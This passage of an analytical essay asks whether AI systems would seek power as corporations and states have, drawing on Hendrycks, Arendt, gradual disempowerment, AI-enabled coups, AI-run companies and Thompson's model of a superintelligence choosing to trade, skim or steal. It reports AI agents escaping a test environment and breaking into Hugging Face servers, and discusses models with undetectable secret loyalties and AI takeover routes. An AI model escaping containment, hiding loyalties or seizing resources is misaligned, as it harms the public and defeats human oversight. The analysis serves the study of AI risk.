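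Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could select among AI systems in a similar way. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must differ, they must resemble the ones they come from, and some variants must spread more than others. Hendrycks thought AI systems would meet all three because rival developers build different systems, new versions keep much of the old ones, and customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

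Hendrycks expected competition to push companies and armies to give AI systems more and more control, because those that held back would lose. The systems that spread most might then be ones that deceive people, gather resources or make themselves hard to switch off. He called such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, which concerns what spreads and does not require a motive. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics without having goals. His argument therefore avoids the objection that power-seeking requires a unified agent.

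Maarten Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. When intelligent people decide which variants to keep, the process is more like dog breeding than the evolution of wolves, and breeders usually want tame animals. Customers and developers may likewise prefer obedient, harmless AI systems, even in a fiercely competitive market. But Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

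Breeding is only partly reassuring, because breeders also get traits they did not choose. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Suppose one AI assistant teaches its users to do a task themselves, and another does the task in a way that leaves them needing its help again. If the first keeps 90 percent of its customers each month and the second keeps 95 percent, then after a year the first will have 28 of every 100 original customers and the second will have 54. The second gains power in Emerson's sense, because its users depend on it. This can happen without the assistant or its developer intending it. But once the developer sees these figures and keeps the second design because of them, the process includes a human choice.

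Selection might work more precisely on AI systems than on organizations, because a developer can copy a trained model exactly, while copying a successful company's structure does not reproduce its staff, customers or reputation. The copied model also stays the same unless somebody changes it. But developers often replace a model with one they have deliberately retrained, and retraining can remove a trait that selection has just favored. Selection would have more influence where many copies with slightly different instructions compete for work, the ones that earn the most are copied automatically, and no one examines how they earned it.

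## Dependence on human members

Corporations and states act only through people, who keep interests of their own and can refuse an order, strike, quit, leak documents or change sides. Organizations cannot copy or retrain their staff the way developers copy and retrain AI models. If organizations have stopped short of total power partly because their members would not cooperate, that is poor evidence that AI systems without such members would stop short too.

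### How members hold an organization back

In the autumn of 1943 the German occupiers of Denmark planned to arrest the country's Jews in a single night. Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, told Danish politicians the date a few days beforehand. As Richard Bernstein recounts in *Violence*, the Danes refused to cooperate, warned Jews to hide and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. More than 7,000 people escaped, and the Germans caught fewer than 500.

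Refusal achieves much less when someone else will do the job. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, the troops went in under other officers, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The two USAID officials who tried to keep Elon Musk's team out of restricted systems also delayed it only briefly.

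Strikes have the same weakness. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out. President Reagan fired the more than 11,000 who did not return within two days, while supervisors, military controllers and non-striking colleagues kept planes flying on a reduced schedule. Iran's oil workers were harder to replace. Their strike in the autumn of 1978 cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to below two million within weeks, and oil was the government's main source of income. The Shah left the country in January 1979. The strike was only one cause of his fall, since huge crowds were demonstrating and soldiers had begun to desert. The Islamic Republic that replaced him has kept better control of its forces. When people protested in 2022 over the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her dress, it suppressed the protests with more violence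 (Perpetrator Studies Network, 2024).

A threat to quit can work without anyone leaving. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. The board's job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, so in this case the members removed a restraint on the company. Many of them held stakes that would gain value as it grew.

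A leak needs only one person. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that program two years later, though the agency kept most of its other powers.

Suppose 100 people know about an illegal plan, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. If only ten people know, it is about 10 percent. One person is enough to expose the plan, but if any 20 of the 100 can carry it out, at least 81 must refuse to stop it that way.

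Soldiers who change sides can bring their weapons with them. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On violence*, pointed out that governments always have better weapons than rebels, but this helps only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within a few hours. The Soviet Union crushed the revolution soon afterward with troops from outside Hungary, who had fewer ties to the people they were fighting.

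### States as a model for systems of many agents

In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Elsner (2024) suggests that states already resemble superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Elsner thinks the best candidates for a practical superintelligence are systems made up of many intelligent agents. A state is already such a system. It unites people with different abilities and aims, and achieves things that no individual could. Other writers on superintelligence tend to assume that nothing like it has ever existed, so they try to predict its behavior from first principles.

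If the comparison holds, the history of states is evidence about problems that AI researchers usually treat as new. One is the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another but has different interests, as Niskanen's bureau does with its sponsor. Another is instrumental convergence. Monarchies, republics and communist states have all raised armies and collected taxes, despite different views of what a state was for. Elsner treats competition between states both as a model of how dangerous AI systems might behave and as a reason governments build such systems.

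Elsner uses political philosophers' long-standing work on restraining states to find solutions for AI and to criticize some that others have proposed. Checks and balances are one solution. A president who needs money from a legislature, approval from a court and cooperation from an army cannot act on personal wishes alone. Vetoes restrained the committee at the fork in the same way.

Elsner also draws on Arendt's concept of legitimacy. Arendt used "power" narrowly, to mean people's ability to act together. Such power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together, whereas violence depends on weapons and, up to a point, doesn't require many people. Legitimacy comes from the group's original agreement to act together. People continue that consent by supporting the group's laws and institutions, and they can withdraw it.

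Arendt illustrates this with the French revolt of May 1968, when President de Gaulle traveled to Germany to see the generals of the French forces there. He needed their support and made concessions to get it. If he could have given them orders, Arendt observes, he would not have had to leave Paris.

Elsner argues that checks and balances and legitimacy describe how the preferences of a state's constituents limit what it does, and that similar limits could apply to artificial systems. Those limits would require members who can disagree. A hundred AI agents running the same model might nearly always reach the same decision, and vetoes make no difference when all members rank the options the same way. Legitimacy is even harder to transfer, because a developer learns little from an agent's support for the system if the developer can train the agent to support it. Elsner's idea makes more sense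 for a system that still needs people who can stop working for it.

Even where rulers do need people, legitimacy offers limited protection. Arendt thought that violence could destroy power but never create it. She believed Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in a massacre against Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. She also thought robot soldiers might free rulers from needing people at all, because they could let one man with a push button destroy anyone he liked. Elsner makes a more cautious version of this point, warning that advances in computing could destabilize the international order by reducing how many people take part in a state's decisions.

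### What oil does to governments

Oil has already made some rulers less dependent on their citizens. A government funded by taxes needs people who earn money and are reasonably willing to pay them, whereas one that sells oil can fund its police and army without taxing most citizens. Political scientists call the latter a rentier state and have debated for decades whether oil keeps such states undemocratic.

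In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10, measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of national income, and controlled for wealth, religion and earlier levels of democracy. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. He found tentative evidence that low taxes and generous public spending explained part of the effect, and that military spending explained another part.

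Ross's measure of oil dependence, oil exports as a share of national income, can rise even when a country sells no more oil. A country with $10 billion of oil exports and a national income of $40 billion scores 25 percent. If a dictator ruins the rest of the economy and income falls to $20 billion, the score rises to 50 percent. In that case dictatorship would cause oil dependence, not the reverse. Kevin Tsui reduced this problem in a 2011 study by looking at the size and timing of oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than Ross's measure does. He found that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years.

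Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole theory in the same year. They argued that comparisons between countries mix the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They instead followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their results suggested that countries became less authoritarian.

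In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy only since the 1970s. Until then foreign companies had taken much of the profit, so governments did not yet have the money that was supposed to make them independent of their citizens. This explanation fits the theory but leaves only a few decades of evidence to support it. Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis, published the same year, found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, though its strength varied by region.

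Oil probably does more to keep dictatorships in place than to destroy democracies. Norway had been a democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is one. Oil can replace taxpayers, but not soldiers, clerks or the workers who pump it, as the strike of 1978 showed. A technology that replaced all of these people could have a much larger effect, although no country's history shows how large.

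### Gradual disempowerment

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), AI could become such a technology. The paper argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because states need those citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It cites Charles Tilly's view that this need helped make states more inclusive, and research that explains public education and broad political participation in a similar way. It also points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

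The need could disappear without anyone planning it. In simplified form, the process might run like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages. The government then has less to lose if its citizens are sick, badly educated or angry.
3. Ministries and armies automate too, which leaves fewer officials and soldiers who could refuse an order.
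4. The companies and officials who gain influence shape laws and public opinion in ways that speed up the earlier steps.

A general strike threatens most of a government's income if workers provide 80 of every 100 dollars it collects, but at most 10 of every 100 if AI companies provide the other 90 and can operate without the strikers.

None of these steps has to involve power-seeking. A ministry may automate its benefit claims only to save money, and the AI system may have no aim beyond processing them. Drexler would probably call the overall result a tropism, but it would still remove a check on anyone who did seek power. It would also make Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody" literally true. She thought bureaucracy the most tyrannical form of government because no one is left to answer for what it does.

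A critic could object that people have political influence for reasons other than their usefulness. Most retired people neither work nor fight, but they vote, and few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions. However, retirees have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so many other people defend pensions too. It is less clear that a government would treat everybody this well if hardly anyone worked.

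Citizens would also have their own AI systems, which could explain new laws, uncover corruption and help people organize. A good AI adviser would presumably tell them that they were losing influence. They might still be unable to stop it, because any company or country that slowed down alone could lose out to its rivals. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how strong competition is, and on whether voters, while governments still need them, limit automation in the army and the civil service.

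### Coups with few helpers

Somebody could also use AI to seize power quickly. The leaders of a coup have always needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the government running afterward. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally. The leader of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty to one person that ordinary tests do not detect. Models that help build their successors might pass this loyalty on. A small group could also have exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

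Fewer people could also leak the plan if it needed fewer human helpers. AI agents could expose it instead, but if 100 copies of one model nearly always behave alike, using all of them is little more likely to lead to exposure than using one. This uniformity could also protect against coups, because if the model reliably refuses to help, the conspirators cannot find a more willing copy, as Xu's superiors found other officers. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend training models to refuse such requests, checking them for secret loyalties, and preventing any one person from controlling the most capable systems.

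Governments are an obstacle to a coup by a company. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* criticizes people who work on AI for picturing its future as a competition between companies in which governments barely matter. If the winning company wanted to prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI, it would have to gain control of every government on Earth, and there is little reason to think governments would let it. This is a good objection as long as governments can still arrest executives and seize computers. It does not apply to a head of state who already controls the police and army.

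The conspirators would also have to trust their AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues in a comment that a person who tried to seize power this way would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because people could not easily control the AI at the same time. The reader adds that if the AI did hand power to the person who ordered the coup, that would suggest alignment was working. This danger might deter a cautious leader, but leaders of ordinary coups face a similar risk from their own generals, and many have gone ahead.

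### The dismissals at OpenAI

The people who train and test models are the most likely to discover a secret loyalty, so it matters whether they can safely report what they find. A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard this can be to judge from outside. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report by Chan (2026), says that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust".

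In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no further details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter adds that communications about the dismissals may have discouraged others from speaking openly about safety.

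OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan notes that it gave no further details of what they had done. Both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in defending their actions, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what information was involved.

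Whichever side is right, the company could remove the researchers from their jobs but could not stop them from publishing their version of events. An AI system that monitored other AI systems would have no career to lose, and it could not go public unless its developers gave it a way to do so.

### Whether ambition would leave too

People are also a source of an organization's ambition, as the theories about managers and officials suggest, so replacing them might make organizations seek power less. AI agents without careers would have no reason to invent departments to win promotion. Clive and his colleagues became rich in Bengal, and an East India Company with automated trading posts would have had no officers hoping to do the same. The OpenAI employees who defeated their board in 2023 might have cared less about the outcome if they had not owned stakes in the company.

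Other reasons for seeking power would remain. An AI system that took over the health official's task would still need money for it, and language models may reproduce human ambition, as Drexler warned.

A more immediate problem is that automation is unlikely to replace everyone at once. Owners and heads of government will probably keep their positions longest, because they decide whom to replace. If AI systems replace clerks, engineers and soldiers first, leaders will still have their ambitions when many of the people who could have frustrated them are gone. Arendt thought that the wish to rule was connected to the readiness to submit, and that people who strongly dislike obeying often have little wish to command. If so, an organization that replaces its least obedient members with compliant machines may also lose some of its least ambitious ones.

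Automation could make everyday empire-building rarer while making a seizure of power easier. Evidence about everyday empire-building will probably appear first. If a ministry automated most of its middle management and its budget requests kept growing as fast as before, the managers' career ambitions could not have been the main reason for the growth.

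## Legal limits and rival organizations

Outsiders as well as members can stop an organization. The law creates corporations and sets out what they may own and do. A court can fine a corporation, imprison its officers, split it up or dissolve it. States have no such authority above them, but their rivals can restrain them. If these outside restraints explain why organizations gain no more power than they do, their record is a poor guide to how an AI system that escapes such restraints would behave.

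### From a stated purpose to any lawful business

In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a bridge over the Charles River. The company could collect tolls for forty years, and it had to pay Harvard College £200 a year for lost ferry income. Most early American corporations were created by similar special legislative acts, which named a purpose and often limited how much the company could own or how long it could last.

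Limiting a company's purpose also limits its means. In 1875 Britain's highest court voided a company's contract to finance a railway in Belgium because its founding document allowed it to make railway carriages but not to finance railways. The judges held that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make the contract valid. Under such a rule, a carriage maker cannot move into finance just because money would help with whatever it might want to do later.

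General incorporation laws, which let anyone form a company by filing papers, gradually removed these limits. New York's law of 1811 still capped a manufacturing company's capital at $100,000 and its life at twenty years. New Jersey let companies own shares in other companies from 1889 and form for any lawful purpose from 1896. Reformers wanted general laws because special charters encouraged bribery and favored people with political connections. But the change also made corporations more retargetable, since new owners could direct the same company toward almost anything.

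Writing about the railroads in 1869, when many of the old limits still applied, Charles Francis Adams Jr. warned that corporations "bid fair soon to be the masters of their creator". Ramirez quotes the warning in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*.

### Breaking up and closing companies

Ohio's supreme court ruled in 1892 that Standard Oil of Ohio had exceeded its charter by handing control to the trustees of a national oil trust. The owners eventually regrouped under a New Jersey company, which a new law in that state allowed to own all the others. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the business into 34 companies. Shareholders received stock in each company, and the stock soon rose so much that John D. Rockefeller, the largest shareholder, became richer than before. The breakup ended one organization's control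 of the industry without taking anything from its owners. Two of the largest pieces, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

In 1974 the government sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, and in 1982 the company agreed to a breakup. In 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. One of the seven later bought three of the others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T and took its name. By then cable and mobile companies were competing with it, so the merged company was far from the old monopoly.

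The East India Company, which had conquered much of India, lost its power in stages. Parliament opened the India trade to competitors in 1813, ended the Company's trading business in 1833, and transferred its government of India to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior official of the Company, drafted its petition against the transfer. The Company was dissolved in 1874.

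The Company had employed more than 200,000 soldiers before the rebellion, but it opposed Parliament only with arguments. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where courts and police could reach them. Since 1833 the law had also guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5 percent from Indian taxes, and they kept it after the transfer. Many officers went on doing the same work for the Crown. As with USAID, the people who might have defended the organization could get much of what they wanted without it. Most of the Company's power over India passed to the British state, which no court could dissolve.

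### When punishment is too costly to use

Prosecutors rarely need to dissolve a company if they can make crime unprofitable. If a price-fixing scheme earns $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of ending in conviction, the fine has to exceed $500 million for the scheme to lose money on average. Prison sentences can deter managers directly. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, was sentenced to 24 years in 2006, though a judge later reduced this to 14.

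Many lawyers believed that convicting a company could destroy it, because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. Most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, defense lawyers used the story to steer prosecutors away from convictions. Prosecutors increasingly made agreements instead, in which a company typically avoids conviction by paying a fine and promising reforms.

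In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. He concluded that prosecutors should convict more companies and save the agreements for extraordinary cases. The finding may understate the risk of conviction, because prosecutors may have offered agreements to the companies most likely to collapse. Andersen was unusually vulnerable, since its business depended on its clients' trust and on permission to audit. Still, the study suggests that prosecutors had been giving up a threat of conviction that they could have used.

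Judges in the latest large antitrust cases have also avoided breaking companies up, the harshest remedy. Federal judges found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and advertising technology, but neither judge broke it up. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered changes to the advertising system instead. She called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* lists three failed government attempts to break up major technology companies, the third being a case against Meta that the government lost in November 2025. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

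Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the judges let Google keep the tools it had used to break the law. Vaheesan works for an institute that had supported the government in both cases. The outcome could still change. The government told an appeals court in July that the search remedies were too weak (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and it has not ruled out an appeal in the advertising case. Lighter remedies may also work, but a company that has become hard to break up has some protection from the law, whether or not it grew to gain that protection.

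### Choosing and changing the rules

Corporations can lobby for better laws or move to a state that already has them. In 1913, Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's corporate law. Companies went to Delaware, which had copied the earlier, looser rules, and most never came back. In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

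States compete in this way because companies pay fees to register. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that this competition leads toward no meaningful regulation, since corporations generally want none and can choose who regulates them. Most academics instead believe that competition makes states responsive to investors, according to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). A company can avoid only some laws by moving its registration. One registered in Delaware must still obey California's pollution laws when it runs a factory there, and Standard Oil's move to New Jersey did not protect it from the federal government.

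### What restrains states

No court can dissolve France or the United States. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and owed compensation. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. States therefore have to protect themselves, which was Waltz's starting point.

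Rivals can restrain a state by joining forces. Suppose one state has 40 percent of all military strength and five others have 12 percent each. Any four of the five can outmatch it with 48 percent, but each of the five would prefer to leave the fighting to the other four. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815 before they defeated it for good. Rivalry also gives every state a reason to arm, so it can limit any one state's conquests while increasing the power they all hold.

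Constitutions restrain states from inside. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, and he returned the mills the same day. The court had no troops to enforce its ruling, so its power depended on whether officials were willing to obey it and whether Truman expected them to.

A government may gain power by accepting limits. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that Parliament's victory over the Crown in 1688 made lenders trust the English government more, because the king could no longer easily refuse to repay them. Public debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for war with France. A state that seeks power will therefore not always resist limits, though it may accept only those that help it.

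### Companies without human members

An AI system is not a legal person in American law, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. It cannot own property or make contracts for itself, and nobody can sue it. If an AI agent earns money, the money belongs to a person or a company, and anyone the agent harms has to find a person or company to hold responsible. An AI system is also easier to stop than a company because it has no right to a hearing before its owner deletes it, while a company can contest its dissolution in court.

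The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing law already offers software a way around this. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
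3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software could then buy land or hire a lawyer through the LLC. If a court required every LLC to have a member, the founder could create two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

Bayern also describes an LLC with 1,000 human members, picked mostly at random and paid a small sum to join. Its agreement puts software in charge, and any change to the agreement needs 990 votes. Because 20 members have promised always to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, and the software stays in charge. Like the committee at the fork, this group is stuck with its default, which here is whatever the software decides. The vetoes that would restrain a human leader therefore keep the members from controlling the software.

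Matt Scherer, a lawyer, replied that courts would not accept a company without members, because the statutes define an LLC as an organization of one or more persons or are written on the assumption that members or managers will run it. Bayern answered that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's law allows for periods when an LLC has no members. Only one state would have to accept the method, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it. The company would still have to obey outside regulation, and a court might dissolve it. It is uncertain whether courts would accept such a company, because Bayern argues from the statutes and not from any ruling on one.

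LoPucki thinks the result would be extremely dangerous if Bayern is right. Companies run by software would have their greatest advantage in crime, because they could not be arrested or deterred by punishment. They could hide behind the anonymous companies that most American states sell, and move to another jurisdiction whenever one tried to regulate them. LoPucki wrote this before today's AI agents existed, but the argument does not depend on how the software works.

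*How to Count AIs* proposes using the same legal form to control AI systems. They could run companies, but identifiable humans would have to own the companies, and a company could act only with a secure digital certificate that linked each action to it. The paper answers LoPucki's worry about moving abroad by suggesting that governments could require registration for access to American markets and computing power. The threat of losing the company's money and computers would restrain the AI systems only while they could not get enough of either elsewhere.

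Limited liability could weaken the threat. If an owner's AI agents caused a $20 million loss, a single company with $20 million could pay in full, but if the owner had split the agents among twenty companies with $1 million each, the company responsible could pay only $1 million and the victims would bear the other $19 million. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca, who argues that owners could easily split their agents up this way because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Zucca adds that many of these entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm across all of them at once. An insurer that covered a hundred such companies could face a hundred claims in the same week.

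### Bans and an experiment

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, most recently in 2026. These bans change little for now, because AI systems had no such status, but they stop judges from creating it. AI Frontiers notes that the bans leave open whether an AI system can run a company that is itself a legal person.

A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and would make owners or users responsible for any harm the systems cause. It would also void any attempt to hold an AI system liable, which would rule out the incentives that the proposal in *How to Count AIs* is meant to create.

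Delaware may try the reverse. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes a proposed "artificial intelligence company" that would be directed by an AI agent and could own property, sue and be sued. Its one member, a person or an organization, would have to give it enough capital or lose limited liability, which partly answers Zucca's objection. The companies could operate only in a supervised trial. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that, as of November 19, 2026, the proposal was still a draft and had not been introduced in the legislature. The proposal would also exempt many of the records that companies give regulators from the state's freedom of information law, which might make it hard for outsiders to judge how the trial was going.

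Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs an AI company, argued in Fortune (2026) that legal form would give courts a defined entity to hold responsible and order to pay damages. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reply that companies run only by machines would start a slide toward human disempowerment. They want natural persons to keep control of AI systems, and courts to be able to read how the systems reached their decisions. Both sides could be right, because a company that owns property can be made to pay damages from it but can also accumulate more.

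### When a powerful AI would trade

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple model to examine when an AI system much stronger than the people around it would still restrain itself. The AI wants zinc, which humans own, and gives no weight to human welfare.

In the first version, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and humans then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI would rather steal than buy, unless it would be punished. If humans would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and buys. If they would be worse off, it expects no punishment and steals. Prosecutors who feared another Andersen faced a similar problem, because punishing a company could hurt thousands of innocent people.

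In the next version, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI no longer trades, because it can take zinc without paying. But if it takes everything, people leave and it gets less in later years, so it may do better to "skim", taking little enough that they stay.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. Let δ be the value it places on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. It skims if

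δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, skimming is better when δ is at least 40/80, or 0.5. The same condition applies when the AI has no rivals and humans cannot leave, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. The AI then behaves like a ruler who sets taxes low enough to keep the economy going.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. Even an AI with only one opportunity to steal might pay in advance, because humans could otherwise refuse to produce more than they need to survive.

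This conclusion depends heavily on the AI's need for human labor. In the example, *s* is low because humans stop producing after a theft. If the AI could run the mines with robots, *s* would be higher:

| Yearly income after stealing everything (*s*) | Patience needed to prefer skimming (δ) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 60 or more | No amount is enough |

Thompson assumes that *s* is always lower than *T*, which rules out the last row. A patient AI might skim for ten years while it built the robots, and then take everything. Thompson does consider an AI that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that humans could pay it not to harm them. But they would need to have something it wanted and could not simply take.

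The AI may also be less patient than Thompson expects. Thompson reasons that a system with backups could last indefinitely and would therefore care about the distant future. But developers often replace a model within a year or two, and a system that expected to be replaced might take what it could while it was running, unless it also cared about what happened afterward.

Competition protects humans only if some rival would take less from them. Thompson acknowledges that AI systems might collude, which would leave humans with no better alternative. Copies of one model would probably behave alike, so they might collude more easily than rival states do.

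## Why corporations have not taken over, and whether AI systems differ

No corporation has come close to ruling the world. Grace (2022) uses this record to argue against predictions of an AI catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction). Corporations are some of the best evidence that power-seeking is common, but they also seem to show that people can contain it.

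### An argument that proves too much

Grace reduces the case for catastrophe from AI to three claims. The first is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. The second is that those goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the right ones and most goals would give it a reason to control everything. The third is that systems with bad goals will then be able to take control from humans, either suddenly or gradually.

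Grace then restates the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals because doing so pays. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals either, and a company that cares only about revenue may be useful for years before it has enough influence to do great harm. A large company can also do things that no individual could, so it should gain power faster than individuals do. A few points about machine learning don't carry over, but she doesn't think the argument needs them. The argument then implies that corporations will probably ruin humanity's future. Hardly anyone expects this, though corporations do cause real problems.

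If an argument leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it must have a false premise or leave something out. It may overlook how difficult a takeover would be. Grace gives her own wish for romance as an example. Control of the universe would presumably help her find a partner, but getting it would take so much effort and so many resources that it is never the best way to find one. The same is true of a company that wants to sell more shoes. If this is why corporations have not taken over, their record is little evidence about whether anyone could stop a takeover, because they had no reason to attempt one.

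### Whether governments are the better comparison

Some governments are more powerful than any corporation. The United States government spends roughly ten times as much each year as the largest company takes in, and it has an army. Governments are therefore also evidence of how dangerous powerful organizations can be, and their record is worse than that of corporations. Several have built large nuclear arsenals, and some have come close to using them. During the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, American ships tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer talked him out of it.

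Governments may also be why corporations look so tame. They would not let a company keep nuclear weapons, so nobody knows how many companies would want them. The East India Company was allowed to keep an army and used it to conquer much of India.

The record of governments, however, supports only part of the case for catastrophe. States built nuclear weapons largely to protect themselves from one another, so a nuclear war would be a disaster that resulted from power-seeking. But it would probably leave nobody in control, while the argument Grace criticizes predicts that AI systems will gain lasting control over everyone. No government has gained such control, and every past empire eventually lost to a rival or broke up.

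### What corporations lack

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied to Grace that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because it employs only a small part of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one in 4,000 people. To overpower everyone else, a company that size would have to get far more out of each worker than other organizations do. In practice, companies waste much of their workers' effort, because employees only partly share the company's goals and coordinating them takes a lot of work.

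AI systems can become more capable through better designs and more computers, and Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep improving them until some could overpower humanity. People want to do very hard things, such as ending all disease, and competition makes other aims harder. For example, an AI system that places advertisements well enough to win an election is no longer good enough once the other party has one too.

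However, the level of capability needed for a takeover may rise as well. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a much smaller force with modern weapons might have been enough. A force that small could not conquer a modern country, because the defenders have better weapons too. People may likewise use some AI systems to restrain others, but this will work only if the systems doing the restraining do not side with the ones they are meant to restrain.

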